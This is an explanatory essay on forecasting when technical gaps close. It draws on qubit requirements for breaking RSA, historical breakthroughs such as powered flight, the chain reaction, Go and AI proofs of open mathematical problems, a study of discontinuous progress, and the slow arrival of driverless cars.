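When the requirement falls while the technology improves, the two logarithmic rates add. On comparable hardware, the number of qubits needed to break RSA fell a thousandfold between 2012 and 2025, a rate of 0.53 a year, or a halving every 16 months. If the number of qubits in a machine doubles every 18 months, it grows at a rate of 0.46 a year. Starting from 105 qubits and a requirement of a million in 2025, the gap would take 20 years to close, until 2045, if only the machines improved. It would take 9.2 years, until 2034, if the requirement also kept falling at that rate.

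The forecaster should then check the level at which the two lines meet, about 7,500 qubits here. Gidney's method needs about 1,400 logical qubits, which would leave only about five physical qubits for each. His design uses about 640 physical qubits per logical qubit, counting the whole machine. The surface code can't get close to five, so the requirement for a plain grid can't keep falling at its past rate until 2034.

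If the requirement falls to a floor before the machines reach that level, the date the gap closes doesn't depend on how fast the requirement fell. The time left is the logarithm of the ratio of the floor to present performance, divided by μ, the growth rate of performance. With a floor of 100,000 qubits, the gap closes in about 2040 whether researchers find the last tenfold saving next year or in ten years.

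A single cut in the requirement by a factor of c saves ln(c)/μ years, so the same cut saves more time when the hardware improves more slowly. Gidney's cut, for example, saves 6.5 years at the faster growth rate and 16 at the slower one.

When the requirement rises, its growth rate has to be subtracted from the technology's. In the electric car example, the median range has recently grown by about 3% a year, which would match the petrol figure in about 12 years. If the range of petrol cars also grew by 1% a year, it would take about 18 years, and if it grew by 3%, the gap would never close.

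### Why estimates tend to fall

An estimate of this kind gives the requirement for the best published design. A worse design doesn't replace a better one, so the estimate can only fall unless someone finds a mistake or an omission. Gidney quotes a saying from cryptography, "attacks always get better". A first estimate is therefore better treated as an upper limit, given its assumptions, than as a central guess.

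Researchers can also improve parts of the calculation separately, and Pappalardo and colleagues list the algorithm, the hardware and the error correction. Savings in different parts multiply, so a threefold saving in each would reduce the total 27-fold. But the published total doesn't change until someone redoes the whole calculation. All three advances Gidney relied on were public by the end of 2024, while the accepted figure was still 20 million. A forecaster who had asked which parts of the estimate were out of date, as Jaques did, would have expected the figure to fall.

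Some supposed limits also turn out to be mistaken assumptions. Gidney recalls that people widely assumed factoring an n-bit number needed at least n logical qubits (2,048 for RSA-2048), because arithmetic on an n-bit number seemed to need a register of n qubits. No one had proved this, and the approximate method needs only slightly more than n/2 logical qubits for very large numbers.

How much further an estimate can fall depends partly on how much work has already gone into it. Babbush and colleagues caution that estimates cannot drop indefinitely, and suggest that the one for factoring may be closer to its limit than the one for elliptic-curve encryption, which fewer researchers have studied. They reduced the estimate for elliptic-curve encryption to under half a million qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the previous estimate.

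The ratio of physical to logical qubits shows roughly how much further the qubit requirement can fall. It is about 640 in Gidney's design, 16 in the cat-qubit design and 8 in the smallest atomic one. The ratio can't go below 1 even with perfect qubits, so without a better algorithm the atomic design can shrink by at most a factor of eight. Cain and colleagues expect better codes to reduce the number of qubits by about a factor of two, and they expect much larger savings in running time.

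### When a requirement rises

Published designs tend to leave out some difficulties of real machines. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney assumed a perfect grid, while real chips contain defective qubits that raise the requirement. Gidney did allow for a different problem by adding about 100,000 qubits in case the dense storage worked slightly less well while the machine was reading from it.

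An estimate can also rise because the hardware performs worse than assumed. If cat qubits suffer a bit flip about once an hour instead of once a century, the design by Pappalardo and colleagues needs another layer of error correction and about 45,000 qubits. That doubles the requirement, which delays the forecast date by 18 months if qubit counts double every 18 months. Doubling the rate of phase flips raises the count only to 25,673, so the bit-flip assumption deserves far more of a forecaster's attention.

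New work may also contain mistakes. After Webster and colleagues released their first version, a reader found an error in how the machine would combine its intermediate results. The corrected estimate is still below 100,000 qubits, but an estimate that other researchers have had a year to check is more reliable than one published last week.

People defending against a technology can sometimes raise the requirement deliberately. By Gidney's figures, doubling the length of an RSA key to 4,096 bits increases the logical qubits needed from 1,399 to 2,692 and the number of resource-intensive operations about sixfold. The increase in qubits is slightly less than one doubling, which would take about 17 months. Longer keys would therefore delay the threat only briefly, whereas a new type of encryption could remove it.

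A tighter deadline also raises the requirement. To intercept a Bitcoin payment, a thief has to break an elliptic-curve key in about ten minutes, before the network records the payment. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast chip would need about 25,000 qubits to prepare for the resource-intensive operations at that speed, a small addition to the half a million it already needs. On a machine 100 times slower, the same preparation would take 2.5 million qubits. An atomic computer big enough to break a key over several days might still be far too small to break one in ten minutes. In ordinary engineering projects, customers can also raise the requirement by asking for more while the work is under way.

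### Progress in jumps

The formula with two rates assumes that both ends of the gap move smoothly. Physics World reports that Google's researchers warn against assuming gradual and predictable progress in quantum computing, because progress depends more on overcoming barriers to scaling than on steadily increasing the size of processors. Jaques makes a related point about his own 2088 date, noting that Google improved much else about its chips while adding only 33 qubits. In 2024 it showed that a logical qubit had fewer errors when it was built on a larger grid, and adding qubits would be pointless if that were not so. The qubit count barely reflects this achievement. It could stay almost flat for years while engineers solve such problems and then rise quickly.

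The requirement has also moved in jumps. Gidney's chart has no lower estimate for comparable hardware between 2019 and 2025. Someone who fitted a trend in 2024 to the previous five years would have concluded that the requirement had stopped falling, shortly before it fell twentyfold. The average rate of 0.53 a year comes from only two large drops, so it is weak evidence of when the next drop will come or whether there will be one.

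It may be more realistic to forecast such drops as separate events. For the plain grid, which needs a million qubits, suppose there is an even chance that researchers find one more tenfold saving before the machines are large enough. If the number of qubits doubles every 18 months, the gap closes in either 2040 or 2045. A forecast that assumes a smooth decline, at any speed, would not show that the years in between are less likely than either date. The doubling time matters even more, since at Google's measured rate the two dates become 2061 and 2074.

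In early December 2026 a rumour spread online that AI had broken RSA-2048. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* ("Has RSA-2048 been broken?"; 路老闆, 2026) found no announcement of this from any government, company or research group. The US National Security Agency had said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting the security of some current encryption, but did not name the systems. A fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers would break RSA without a quantum computer, and none of the dates above allow for that.

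## How have apparent technical barriers fallen quickly?

Some gaps that looked like they would take decades to close have closed within a few years. The standard examples are powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used in 2017 to argue that breakthroughs often look far off until shortly before they happen. Progress in sequencing the human genome, playing Go and, in 2026, solving many famous open problems in mathematics was also faster than most people expected. Forecasters can learn from each case by asking how wide the gap looked, what rate of progress people assumed, what changed, and who could have known the gap would close so soon.

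### Powered flight

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested their second glider near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. According to NASA, it produced only a third of the lift that the standard data predicted. When Wilbur tried to turn, the glider began to turn and then swung back the other way.

On the journey home in 1901, Wilbur made a gloomy forecast, which survives in several versions. The best known comes from a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he confessed that he had told Orville men would not fly for 50 years. Renstrom's detailed chronology, *Wilbur & Orville Wright* (2003), confirms that he received a gold medal at a Paris banquet that day but does not record his words. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* gives the forecast as nobody flying in the brothers' lifetimes. The blog post *It was encouraging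 to learn that the work of predecessors could not* quotes the biographer Fred Kelly, whose version is a thousand years. The 50-year figure is Wilbur's own, but he gave it seven years after the forecast, in a speech where he was laughing at himself.

Wilbur Wright had no rate of progress to extrapolate. In a 1908 article for *The Century*, the brothers recalled that the inventor Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 on a flying machine and given up, that Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher had died in their gliders, and that the public had come to put flight in the same class as perpetual motion. The *New York Times* based its forecast on the rate of evolution. In October 1903 it supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flier, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics would need one to ten million years to build a working flying machine. The Wrights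 flew about two months later. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the newspaper's forecast.

What changed was the data. Designers calculated lift as

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

where the coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k was a constant that engineers had taken to be 0.005 since the 18th century. The Wrights worked out that k should be 0.0033, which on its own cuts the predicted lift by a third. Then they built a wind tunnel, a six-foot wooden box with a fan at one end, and tested 38 model wings in it. They found that Lilienthal's table of coefficients was largely correct, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, but that the curve of his wings was inefficient.

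The Wright brothers designed their 1902 glider from their own measurements and made nearly a thousand flights in it, some of over 600 feet. A movable rudder solved their problem with turning. They still needed an engine, and Wilbur had assumed from the start that carmakers' research would make a light enough one possible. The motor they built was more powerful than planned, so they could add 150 pounds to a 600-pound machine to strengthen it. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the first of 12 seconds and the last of 59.

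By the autumn of 1902 the Wright brothers had good reason to think they were close, but hardly anyone else did. Only five other people watched the first flights in December 1903. When about a dozen journalists came to see the next machine in 1904, the engine ran badly, the machine failed to take off, and they lost interest. After the first flights, however, the duration record rose quickly. On 31 December 1908 Wilbur flew for 2 hours 20 minutes, 143 times as long as the best flight of 1903, which works out at a doubling every eight or nine months. The formula for closing a gap could not have given a date before December 1903, because until then the longest powered flight had lasted effectively no time.

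### The nuclear chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a talk reviewing 25 years of work on changing one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting, ends its account of the talk by warning that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". The report does not put the phrase in quotation marks, so the wording may be the reporter's.

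The judgment was sound for the methods of 1933. Physicists were firing protons at atoms with new high-voltage machines. A proton that hit a nucleus could release energy, but nearly all missed, and the machines used far more energy than they produced. The argument applied to only one method, like Ernest Davis's objection to AlphaCode. The same report predicted that the neutron, discovered the year before, would be a powerful research tool. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it.

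The physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in a newspaper and soon thought of a way round the problem. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, the process would continue by itself. He didn't know which element would do this. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium.

Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The story comes from Szilard's later reminiscences, in which Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said ten per cent. The two accounts imply the same odds but leave different impressions. Fermi was already doing experiments to find out, and giving a 10% chance to something that then happens is not by itself a bad forecast.

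Those experiments soon made the gap measurable. The reproduction factor k (unrelated to the k for lift) is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one, and a self-sustaining reaction needs a k of at least 1. In 1941 Fermi's group measured a k of 0.87 in a stack of uranium oxide and graphite. Purer materials and a better arrangement raised k above 1 in the summer of 1942, and on 2 December Fermi's full-sized pile in Chicago sustained a reaction.

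Someone who measured only the output would have had little warning. When k is below 1, each starting neutron produces 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, counting itself. That total is about 8 when k is 0.87 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the formula gives infinity and the reaction sustains itself.

Fermi's group could track k as it approached 1, but physicists had stopped publishing such results because of the war. The effort also grew enormously, with the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Even Szilard, who saw the possibility before anyone else, could not have told the American government in 1939 that the first bomb was six years away.

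### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. In October 1998, just past the halfway point, researchers had finished about 180 million letters, or 6%. At that average pace, the rest would have taken another 125 years. The project announced completion in April 2003, two and a half years early, although it left out some highly repetitive stretches that other researchers finished only in 2022.

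Going from 6% to nearly 100% in four and a half years takes four doublings, or one every 13 months. Progress was less regular than in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's account, in which the project had sequenced 1% of the genome after seven years, output was doubling every year, and seven more doublings were enough to finish. According to the project's 2001 paper, the rough draft went from about 10% of the genome to over 90% in roughly 15 months, a doubling every five months. The 13-month and five-month figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a draft is an easier standard than a finished sequence.

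The straight line was misleading mainly because researchers used the early years, as planned, to map the genome and make sequencing cheaper rather than to sequence in bulk. Then new automated machines arrived. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a private company would sequence the genome within three years, and the public laboratories sped up in response.

Public information was enough to forecast the date. In October 1998, when 6% was finished, the project published a new plan with a target of the end of 2003.

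### Go

In the board game Go, the weaker player can start with a handicap of several stones. In March 2014, the program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Its developer, Rémi Coulom, told *Wired* that year that a program might need another ten years to beat a top player on even terms, but added that he didn't like making predictions.

Katja Grace's 2013 review *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. At that rate, a four-stone gap would close in about 2018, though one game is thin evidence for the size of the gap, and the last stones might have been the hardest to gain. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. This was two years earlier than the trend implied and eight years earlier than Coulom had estimated.

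Earlier Go programs chose moves largely by playing out many partly random games from the current position. AlphaGo added two neural networks. One suggested promising moves, based on training on 30 million positions from games between strong human players and on games against itself. The other estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to rely on random games alone. DeepMind also used far more computing power than its rivals, but the method seems to have mattered more. In DeepMind's 2016 paper, AlphaGo on a single machine was rated about 960 points above the rival program Crazy Stone, enough to win more than 99% of games. Running AlphaGo on many machines added only 250 points.

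Public signs of progress in Go appeared in December 2014, when a group that included DeepMind researchers described a network that could beat an older Go program almost every time without looking ahead. DeepMind's staff later knew much more than the public, because AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and the company kept the result secret until January 2016. Even after the announcement, Lee Sedol predicted that he would lose at most one game to AlphaGo.

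### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. In about six months of 2026, a wave of AI work resolved 32 of the top 100. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

The old rate was therefore less than one problem a year, so a forecaster who extended it would have expected at most one solution in those six months. Nothing in the history of the problems suggested that the rate would change. Because a proof is either complete or not, a count of solved problems can hide years of steady improvement, as can the completion rate for 50-step jobs. Such improvement probably explains part of the change, but nobody has measured how much.

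Contest results were a better warning. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%. But Olympiad problems are meant to take a few hours, while professional mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many open problems, so the result didn't make it obvious that AI would start solving open problems about a year later.

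Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. djbinder therefore found no support for the explanation that AI merely disproved false conjectures, which a computer can sometimes do by searching for a counterexample. At the pace of 2026, solving the remaining 68 problems in the top 100 would take about 13 months. It may take longer if they are harder than the ones already solved, or less time if the systems keep improving.

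### Why the gaps closed quickly

| Case | Steady progress that looked slow | New method | Surge of effort | Known mainly to insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Lighter engines | Wind-tunnel data, better control | None | Yes, for several years |
| Chain reaction | Little | Fission by neutrons | Wartime programme | Yes, through secrecy |
| Human genome | Sequencing output | Automated machines | Race with a private company | No |
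| Go | About one stone a year | Neural networks | DeepMind's staff and computers | Yes, for about three months |
| Open problems | Probably | AI systems that write proofs | Spending on AI | Partly |

These causes call for different responses from a forecaster. Where progress has been steady and only looked slow, a forecaster can estimate the closing date from the size of the gap and the rate of progress, provided someone finds the right scale for measuring them. Sequencing output and Go handicaps were two such scales, and the data for both were public.

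A new method can make the measured gap irrelevant. Rutherford could have measured the efficiency of proton beams for another decade without learning anything about when uranium would produce power. The forecaster needs a separate estimate for each possible route, as with rival designs for a quantum computer, and should assign some probability to a route nobody has thought of.

A surge of effort raises the improvement rate. Outsiders can sometimes see a surge coming in budgets, but it tends to follow a discovery that makes the goal look achievable. No government would have spent billions on a chain reaction in 1937, before fission was discovered. Forecasters who treat the discovery and the funding as independent events will therefore underestimate the chance that both will happen.

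Secrecy shortens the time between the first public sign of progress and the result, so a gap appears to close more suddenly even though it closes no faster. People who learned about flight from Wilbur Wright's demonstrations in France in 1908 saw a machine that could already stay up for over an hour, but they had missed the five years of improvement that led to it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues against waiting until human-level AI is clearly close to work on its safety. The title refers to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those in a room with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mostly because everyone hears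 it and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects the signs of human-level AI to be more like smoke, which people can always explain away.

Yudkowsky argues that a researcher who can't see a way to reach a goal feels much the same whether the goal is fifty years away or two, and tends to say "decades" in both cases. If experts are equally likely to say this at either distance, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate. He accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but objects that they would have said it however far away the goal was.

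He gives several reasons why the feeling lasts so long. The people who know most determine when a breakthrough happens, and most commentators are not among them. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have. According to an informal estimate he collected, one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of machine learning could do, at best, about five years earlier. So someone who finds today's work exhausting is poorly placed to predict what will be easy in five years.

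He also suspects that many confident forecasts don't rest on any model of progress. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50 to 60%. Language models passed 80% in 2019, so the forecast seems to have been correct by less than a year.

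The five cases support Yudkowsky best when nobody had a scale for measuring progress. In 1901 Wilbur Wright knew as much about flying as almost anyone alive, and still couldn't tell that he was two years from doing it. Once a suitable scale existed, people could better tell whether success was near. Fermi's group could see that 0.87 was close to 1. The trend in Go gave 2018 when the developer of a leading program was guessing 2024, and the genome plan was right to within a year. This suggests putting little weight on an expert's sense of difficulty, and much more on a measured trend if there is one. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, and thinks people can rarely time a major breakthrough with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

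### The stories people remember

One objection is that people repeat these stories because the outcomes were surprising. They rarely mention the forecasts that a machine was fifty years away that turned out to be right, or the many that turned out to be too short.

Some inventions will arrive soon after experts predict a long wait, even if every forecast is sound. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Suppose there are 1,000 hoped-for inventions, each with a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The average wait for each remains fifty years for as long as it hasn't arrived, yet about 40 of them will arrive within two years. A historian who studied only those 40 would find that an expert had placed each one fifty years away shortly before it appeared, even though none of the experts had made a mistake.

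Two or three famous cases aren't enough to show that experts are too pessimistic. Someone would have to collect all the forecasts of "fifty years", including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true early. In this example, about 10% should come true within five years even if experts aren't too pessimistic. A much higher share would mean that experts tend to predict breakthroughs later than they happen.

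Other forecasts have been too optimistic, including those for driverless cars, fusion power and early aviation. In January 1908, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur noted that three aviation pioneers had predicted two years earlier that someone in France would surpass the brothers' feats within three months. He still held to his own prediction that anyone working independently would need at least five years. Ten months later in Paris, he said that his mistake in 1901 had made him give up predictions permanently.

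The objection is strong against the claim that experts usually expect breakthroughs later than they happen, but it weakens the claim that there may be no warning much less. The person rolling the die gets no warning either, however good the forecast. But that person knows the chance of success on each roll, while forecasters have to estimate the chance for a real invention. They could base the estimate on a larger set of past technologies, including some that didn't jump.

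### A search for sudden jumps

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) is the most systematic attempt to find out how often technologies leap far ahead of their previous trend. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, last updated it substantially in 2020. Its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions, many in answer to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They then looked for measures with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to superconductors.

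They measured each jump by how many years early it came:

size of jump = (new level − last level) / yearly rate − years since the last level

In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. It now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with the logarithms of the values.

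AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

| | All jumps | Robust jumps |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
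| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large robust jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missiles and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

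The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, so their sample has the same bias as the anecdotes, though they acknowledge this and include the trends that didn't jump. Nearly a third of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point, and the researchers treat that share as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Some results also depend on the assumed curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating trend that fits the earlier ships better.

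A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had jumped far ahead of its trend. Penicillin produced no abrupt drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because the previous treatment also worked, though it was much more unpleasant. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor and two obscure earlier machines look like bigger jumps. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of a very short trend. The ratings of chess programs rose very smoothly from 1984 to 2018, though Grace notes a single rating that was four years ahead of the trend.

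### What caused the jumps

The causes resemble those in the five cases. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended on new physics. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight, and the first nuclear weapons were then more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best of them. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time but nobody had wanted one, because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. A capability that few people are trying to improve can jump as soon as someone decides to pay for it. This may be why features such as ship size and building height jumped much more often than measures closer to a product's main purpose.

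Two of the events followed from steady progress on a different measure. Aeroplanes got faster almost every year after 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far. The Wrights' first machine could reach about 30 miles an hour, no faster than the best ocean liners of a few years later. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, their converted bomber was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record jumped to reflect 16 years of progress at once. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. Grace points out that someone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted that jump.

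When a use has several requirements and a technology already exceeds all but one, the date the use begins depends on when the technology meets the last one. The use may then begin at a level of performance far above what anyone previously had.

### How likely a jump is

AI Impacts found an average of about one large robust jump per trend in a thousand years, which implies about a 1% chance of one during a ten-year forecast. These jumps are rare but large, and they supplied about 16% of all progress in an average trend, measured in logarithms. So if a technology eventually meets a requirement that lies at a random point along its path, there is up to a 16% chance that it will do so in a sudden jump.

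Neither figure applies easily to a fast technology, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of previous progress. The fourfold gain in speed from the 1919 flight counts as 351 years of progress in carrying military payloads across the Atlantic, because ships had improved so slowly. For AI time horizons, which METR found to double about every seven months, a fourfold gain equals about 14 months of progress and would not count as a jump. To be a century ahead of that trend, an AI system would have to make about 171 doublings at once. The study is good evidence that slow technologies sometimes leap ahead, but its measure would not count leaps in AI large enough to ruin a five-year forecast.

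Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in that rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should consider faster progress more likely from then on.

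Technical barriers don't always fall quickly. After the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians built four more record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the tallest of them 146.5 metres high. Nobody then built anything more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower, over four thousand years later.

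## Why have some small gaps stayed open for years?

Driverless cars and fusion power both improved very quickly at first and seemed close to success, but the remaining gaps lasted for decades, for different reasons. Driverless cars kept getting better, but their remaining failures became rarer and more varied. In magnetic fusion, the main measure of progress stopped rising in 1995, largely because nobody finished a bigger machine.

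### From the desert to Phoenix

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best one got stuck after 7.4 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a new course of 132 miles. The distance a vehicle could cover rose 18-fold in 19 months, which is a doubling every four and a half months.

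By 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads, and carmakers soon began promising their own by specific dates. Nissan said in 2013 that it would sell autonomous cars by 2020. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car with no steering wheel in taxi services by 2021, and in 2017 General Motors planned a driverless taxi service for 2019. All three missed their dates. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

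The gap looked small because cars could already do most of the driving, but it was huge when measured in miles between serious mistakes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, put the record of American drivers at 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one injury every 1.3 million miles and one death every 92 million. Going from 132 miles to 1.3 million takes 13 doublings, and going to 92 million takes 19. The comparison is rough, because most failures that stop a car in the desert wouldn't hurt anyone. But if cars had kept improving at the pace of the desert races, they would have matched human drivers on injuries by late 2010 and on deaths by early 2013. The size of the gap alone doesn't explain the delay, so the rate of improvement must have fallen too.

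### The bet between Lee and Avent

In November 2010 the journalist Timothy Lee and the writer Ryan Avent argued on Twitter about whether Avent's infant daughter would ever need to learn to drive. They bet $500 on it, and Lee published the terms in *A Bet* (2010). Avent would win if, on her 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, and sleep until it arrived. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, and nobody could help guide it, from inside or remotely.

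Lee thought that driving on typical roads in normal conditions was practically solved, and that the hard part was handling failures. He also expected trouble from timid regulators and from juries, which might punish a rich manufacturer for a crash even if its cars were safer than human drivers. He thought 16 years might be enough to overcome either the technical or the legal obstacles alone. But he expected lawmakers to start serious work only once the cars were about as safe as people, so the two delays would add up rather than overlap.

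Lee won in March 2026. He and Ball then had Avent as a guest on their podcast, *AI Summer*, and the episode summary describes Lee as "right for the wrong reasons". Regulation had mattered less than he expected. Logistics and a long tail of rare, awkward situations had done more to slow Waymo down. The summary compares Google's early demonstrations with those of ChatGPT, which convinced many people that human-level AI was close. Avent's own conclusions were about work, where he expects AI to reshuffle status more than cause mass unemployment.

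The terms of the bet also helped Lee. By 2026 a passenger without a licence could sleep in a driverless taxi in several American cities, but not on a trip of about 140 miles between cities. Waymo employs remote operators, so even a trip that long might have broken the rule against outside help.

Other forecasters missed by less. In *self driving car bets*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano reviews his even-odds bets that driverless taxis would serve ten American cities by July 2023. He lost, but his date was off by about three years at most. He says he now gives a little more weight to certain kinds of sceptical starting assumption. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) reviews the predictions he made in 2018, each with a date attached. Although he was a sceptic, he was still slightly too optimistic about driverless cars.

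### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo's service reached 14 cities on 2 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It added Las Vegas soon afterwards, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 15 cities and over 4,000 cars. The cars make more than 500,000 paid trips a week (Infobae, 2026, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*). In California, however, they drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

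Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would drive about 200 million miles a year. Americans drive about three trillion, some 15,000 times as many. Some of the country's largest cities still hesitate to admit the cars, citing traffic disruption and lost jobs, so Lee was partly right about officials.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found something similar. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026)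 adds that they had 81% fewer injury crashes, and that the reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, on a small sample.

Critics object that Waymo's new, sensor-laden cars are compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. This is a fair reason not to credit the software with the whole safety difference, but it matters less to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver. For injury crashes in most of the places Waymo serves, the gap with human drivers seems to have closed.

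### Why the last failures take longest

Suppose a car can fail in 1,110 different ways, some common and most very rare.

| Kinds of failure | How often each kind occurs | Failures of all these kinds together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 miles |
| 100 | once in 1 million miles | 1 in 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 | once in 100 million miles | 1 in 100,000 miles |

Engineers who fix the ten common kinds of failure make the car about ten times as reliable. The next tenfold gain takes 100 fixes, and they have to drive 100 times as far to see each kind of failure once. A fleet that drives a million miles a month would see a given failure from the middle row about once a month, and one from the bottom row about once every eight years.

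In this example, reliability grows only with the square root of the distance driven, so if the fleet's total mileage doubles every year, reliability doubles every two years. Real failures needn't follow this pattern exactly. One improvement to a car's vision may remove a hundred kinds of failure at once, and engineers can simulate rare events that they have thought of. A fix can also cause a new failure elsewhere.

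Motorway roadworks are one example. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Federal records showed no incident involving motorway construction in Phoenix before the suspension. Each new city also brings different roads and weather, such as ice, which cars trained in Phoenix have rarely encountered.

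### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Rare failures are also slow to measure. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance R that a car drives one mile without a death is 0.9999999891. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is R^n, because every one of those miles has to be free of deaths.

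A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a distance so long that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

R^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death raises that distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 580 million.

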